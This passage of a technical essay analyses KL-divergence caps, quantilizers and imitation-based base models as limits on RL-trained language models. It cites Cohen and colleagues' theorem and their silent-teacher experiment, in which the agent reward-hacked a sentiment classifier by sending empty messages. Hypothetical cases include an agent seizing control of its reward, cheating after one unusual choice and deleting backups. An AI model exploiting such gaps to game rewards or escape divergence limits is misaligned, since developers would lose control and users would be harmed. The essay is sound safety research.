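| Cap of 10 nats for the episode | 10 nats | 10 nats | 10 nats |

The first row is only a guide, since real training doesn't find the best policy and GRPO usually rescales the rewards within each group. The 10-nat limit in the last row allows an average of 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens but only 0.00001 over a million. However, the policy may use all 10 nats on one token.

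The common GRPO formula, which *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) sets out, divides both the reward signal and the KL penalty at each token by the length of the response, so length doesn't change the balance between reward and total KL within a response. *CatalyticMLLM* also divides both. If a recipe instead subtracted the average KL from the reward itself, the penalty per nat would be smaller in longer responses. A switch in behaviour that takes 10 nats would then lower the reward by 0.1β in a response of 100 tokens and by 0.001β in one of 10,000.

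Early work on RL from human preferences used the KL penalty almost as a budget. According to the RLHF Book, the first such paper on language models set a target KL and let a controller adjust the penalty coefficient β. The controller raised β when the measured KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below it, by at most 2% at a time. Runs with different random seeds then settled at the same KL.

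### What an episode cap guarantees about rare events

Suppose an event, such as a leaked password, has probability p under the base model and r under its RL descendant. By the data processing inequality, a cap on the trajectory KL also limits the KL between these outcomes:

r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) ≤ cap

The table gives the largest r that each cap allows.

| Cap for the episode | Base rate of one in a million | One in a billion | One in a trillion |
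|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 52% | 39% |
| 20 nats | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) write in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a KL limit keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy. The table shows that this holds only if the limit is far below ln(1/p), the KL divergence needed to make an event with base probability p certain. For a one-in-a-million event, that is only 13.8 nats.

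If the base model gives an event zero probability, so does every policy with a finite KL divergence from it, however large. But a language model's output layer normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so events have zero probability only when something else rules them out, such as truncated sampling or a block on certain tool calls.

For a given p, an episode cap gives the same guarantee at any length, but p itself may rise in longer tasks because they offer more opportunities for a leak. If the cap limits only the average across all tasks, a cap of 10 nats would permit 1,000 nats on one task in 100. Cohen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining their cap for the worst sequence of environment replies.

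### Quantilizers

A KL cap limits the average log ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to a trajectory, so a few trajectories can still have enormous ratios. A quantilizer limits the ratio for every choice. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility, then samples from the top share q in proportion to their base probabilities. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers in a paper for a 2016 workshop, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her paper.

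If an agent samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states this as a lemma. If the agent samples from the top tenth, any event becomes at most ten times as likely, and the expected harm of any kind is at most ten times what it is under the base distribution.

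A quantilizer's bound is much stronger than a KL cap of the same size. A quantilizer with q = 1/22,000 has a KL of about 10 nats from its base distribution and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to at most one in 45,000. A 10-nat KL cap allows that probability to rise to 52%.

The limit weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step separately. With q = 0.9, the agent drops only the worst tenth of its options at each step, and no action becomes more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as likely. Over 100 steps, these factors can multiply to 1/0.9^100, or about 38,000. An event with a base rate of one in a million could then reach 3.8%. Over 1,000 steps, the factor exceeds 10^45, which is too large for the limit to be useful.

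A forum discussion of quantilizers gives an extreme example. A trading program buys or sells one share each minute. The base distribution gives each choice a probability of 0.5, so neither probability can more than double. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and eventually runs the record as a program, so a million ordinary trades could encode malicious software.

Quantilizing the whole episode keeps the factor at 1/q, but the agent must then rank complete trajectories. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* instead assumes that harm adds up step by step, treats the unknown harm as a penalty term in the reward, and derives an efficient algorithm for decisions over many steps. The trading example violates the assumption about harm, because its harm comes entirely from the combination of trades.

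Carey tested whole-episode quantilization in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward when the real aim was to travel. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked human demonstrations by the flawed reward and trained a network to imitate the highest-ranked ones. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the real aim than RL agents, which exploited the flaw. But they clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations only on the hopping task, when trained on the top 1%, and did somewhat worse on the other two. Quantilization also loses its theoretical guarantee if the stated reward can underestimate the true one without limit.

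According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), methods that limit optimization in this way will probably reduce performance too much, because they restrict the agent's planning everywhere.

### When the base model only imitates a trusted policy

A cap on divergence from the base model is only as safe as the base model. Cohen and colleagues consider a base model trained to imitate a trusted policy, such as the behaviour of careful people. The training keeps KL(trusted‖base) small, and the cap keeps KL(agent‖base) small. But KL(agent‖trusted) can be infinite, because KL doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points is never more than the sum of their distances to a third.

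For example, suppose people never delete the only backup, but the imitator deletes it with probability 0.001 because its data don't rule out doing so. The KL from the people to the imitator is 0.001 nats. If an agent deletes the backup half the time, the KL from the agent to the imitator is 2.76 nats, and the KL from the agent to the people is infinite.

Their Theorem 1 concerns new situations. It assumes that the base model is Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that assigns weight to every computable explanation of its data, halving the initial weight for each additional bit of program length. The proof has four steps.

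1. Take a simple event that has never happened in the agent's history, including the part that people produced.
2. For every program in the predictor, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until this event, but then predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
3. The data so far can't distinguish the two programs. If the longer one needs 20 additional bits, it keeps at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the shorter one's weight.
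4. When the event happens, the predictor therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about one in a million, so the agent can adopt it for about 14 nats.

Those 14 nats are enough for the rest of the agent's life, because each reward-seeking action gives more weight to the programs that predicted it, so the predictor soon expects more such actions. The figure of 20 bits is only an illustration. The real one must cover descriptions of the event and the reward, a short search program, and a history-dependent number whose length Cohen and colleagues admit is harder to understand.

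More training data barely help, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The argument for danger also assumes that near-maximal reward requires something harmful, such as seizing control of the reward, and that the agent is capable enough to work out how to do it. The theorem proves that a policy with small total divergence from the base model exists, but not that RL would find it.

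A cap on total variation distance would be worse than a KL cap, even if the base model were perfectly trustworthy. A second theorem shows that under such a cap, only actions that maximize the flawed reward gain probability. With a cap of 0.1, the agent could give a 10% chance to an action that the base model never takes, which any finite KL cap would forbid.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model then close to the state of the art. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral played the student. A classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. Each episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

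The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a coefficient that worked. Once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty high enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a cap on total divergence into the policy network, set at 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode.

With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student replied with empty messages too, which the classifier rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty messages use few tokens, so the teacher could collect many of these rewards in one episode, and it switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. A limit of 10 nats was too little to change the spacing or force silence throughout, but the teacher used almost all of it moving in that direction.

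Most of the divergence came from the first few responses. Once the transcript contained several empty messages, Mixtral itself gave further ones a high probability, so continuing added little. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, but here the agent exploits it by diverging early to start a pattern that the base model is then likely to continue.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the base model's teacher better than the teacher with a 10-nat budget 85% of the time, and better than the one with a 20-nat budget 89% of the time. The search agent of Zhai and colleagues diverged by a similar amount in each attempt, so these budgets were not unusually large.

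Cohen and colleagues then made the episodes longer while keeping the total KL budget fixed, which lowered the average KL per token. The share of the teacher's responses that were empty stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the transcript came after the switch. That share should have fallen if the average determined how different the policy looked.

A hypothetical policy shows why the average misleads. Suppose a switch costs 8 nats and each token afterwards costs 0.0001.

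| Length of episode | Total KL | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 8.03 nats | 0.031 nats |
| 10,000 tokens | 9.0 nats | 0.0009 nats |

The agent behaves the same way in both rows and stays within a limit of 10 nats, yet its average KL is about 35 times lower in the second. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to think in terms of total KL. The total is the better guide to whether a policy can make such a switch within the limit, although, as the spelling example showed, it doesn't measure whether the switch matters.

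They also argue that the agent moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough to reproduce something that happens in one conversation in 22,000. They doubt that the teacher repeatedly says nothing in even that share of real conversations, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The result could also come from an ordinary bias towards repetition in Mixtral, rather than from the cautious open-mindedness that the theorem attributes to an ideal predictor.

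The evidence is limited and now old. The researchers did three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned to earn much less reward. They say that both the base model and the RL were too weak to test the theory directly. Silence is simple, but not because it maximizes the reward, so the experiment doesn't confirm that the best policies tend to be simple. There appears to be no published replication with a newer model or a long agent task.

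The proposed solution is a different base model, an imitator of the trusted person that asks for help when it is unsure. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible model of that person. If one model gives "delete" a probability of 0 and "keep" a probability of 1, and another gives them 0.002 and 0.998, the imitator gives "delete" 0 and "keep" 0.998, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.002. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so any cap on a policy's KL from the imitator also caps its KL from the person.

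*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the underlying imitator. Under its assumptions, the KL between imitator and demonstrator over t steps grows at most as t^(2/3), so the bound for a task ten times as long is less than five times as large. But nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. An agent kept close to it would also sometimes have to stop and ask, and might give up some superhuman performance.

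### How much safety a known good base provides

The LessWrong post about KL divergence from a known good base starts from an older worry that a powerful optimizer, asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building, might do it by blowing the building up. The author observes that game-playing systems of the 2010s often found solutions of this kind and that language models rarely seem to. They suggest this may be because RL limits how much each update changes a model's action probabilities.

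The reply is that a KL term keeps sentences natural but does little to govern long-term plans. Both sides are right, but about different plans. Suppose a plan requires 50 separate moves, each of which the base model would make only 1% of the time, regardless of the earlier moves. Making all of them reliably requires 230 nats of divergence, so even a loose limit rules the plan out. But suppose the base model starts to cheat in one of every 1,000 attempts and then continues fluently. Making it cheat every time requires only 6.9 nats, all at the point where it starts to cheat, and following the base model's own probabilities after that adds no divergence. A limit on total divergence therefore discourages plans that stay surprising throughout, but offers little protection against plans that look natural after one unusual choice. The burning building could be of the second kind, if the base model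 can continue the plan once it has started to use explosives.

The silent teacher supports the reply's claim about long-term behaviour but not its claim about sentences. A strict cap on total divergence didn't even keep the text natural, because continuing an unnatural pattern added little divergence once it had started.

Another forum writer describes the KL penalty as a more elegant form of quantilization that the field adopted by accident, because outputs became incoherent without it. The field may not keep using it. Developers can also train in several stages and measure each stage's KL only from the previous stage's model. If each of ten stages makes a certain trajectory ten times as likely, the final model produces it ten billion times as often as the base model, even though the change at each stage looks modest.

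### Whether current recipes still use a penalty

Many recipes from 2025 and 2026 have dropped the penalty for diverging from a fixed model. DAPO has none, and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets its coefficient to zero. The RLHF Book reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed theirs to speed up learning, and that Moonshot AI's recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 have no reference policy. Lambert and his co-authors tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for command-line agents. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out.

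Other recipes keep a divergence penalty. *iGRPO* (2026) penalizes divergence from a reference policy at every token, and Zhu and colleagues used a small penalty for their multi-turn agents. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a penalty coefficient of 0.001 on tasks with checkable answers and no penalty in its main runs on other tasks. *CatalyticMLLM* measures divergence from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning instead of from the base model, so its penalty doesn't count the changes made by that fine-tuning.

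One reason the RLHF Book gives for the decline is that verifiable rewards are much harder to exploit than learned reward models. This is a good reason to worry less about inflated scores, but it is less reassuring about side effects, since a program that checks only the final answer won't detect a deleted backup.

The second reason is that long agent tasks have made the mismatch between the rollout policy and the training policy a more urgent problem, so developers limit that divergence instead. In TMax, the mismatch caused no instability below 5 turns, but instability increased beyond 10. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a KL penalty for the same purpose in small models trained from scratch. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed when the reward came only at the end.

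These limits stabilize training, but they don't keep the model close to its base. Even if no update could raise a token's probability by more than 20%, 50 updates could raise it by a factor of about 9,100.
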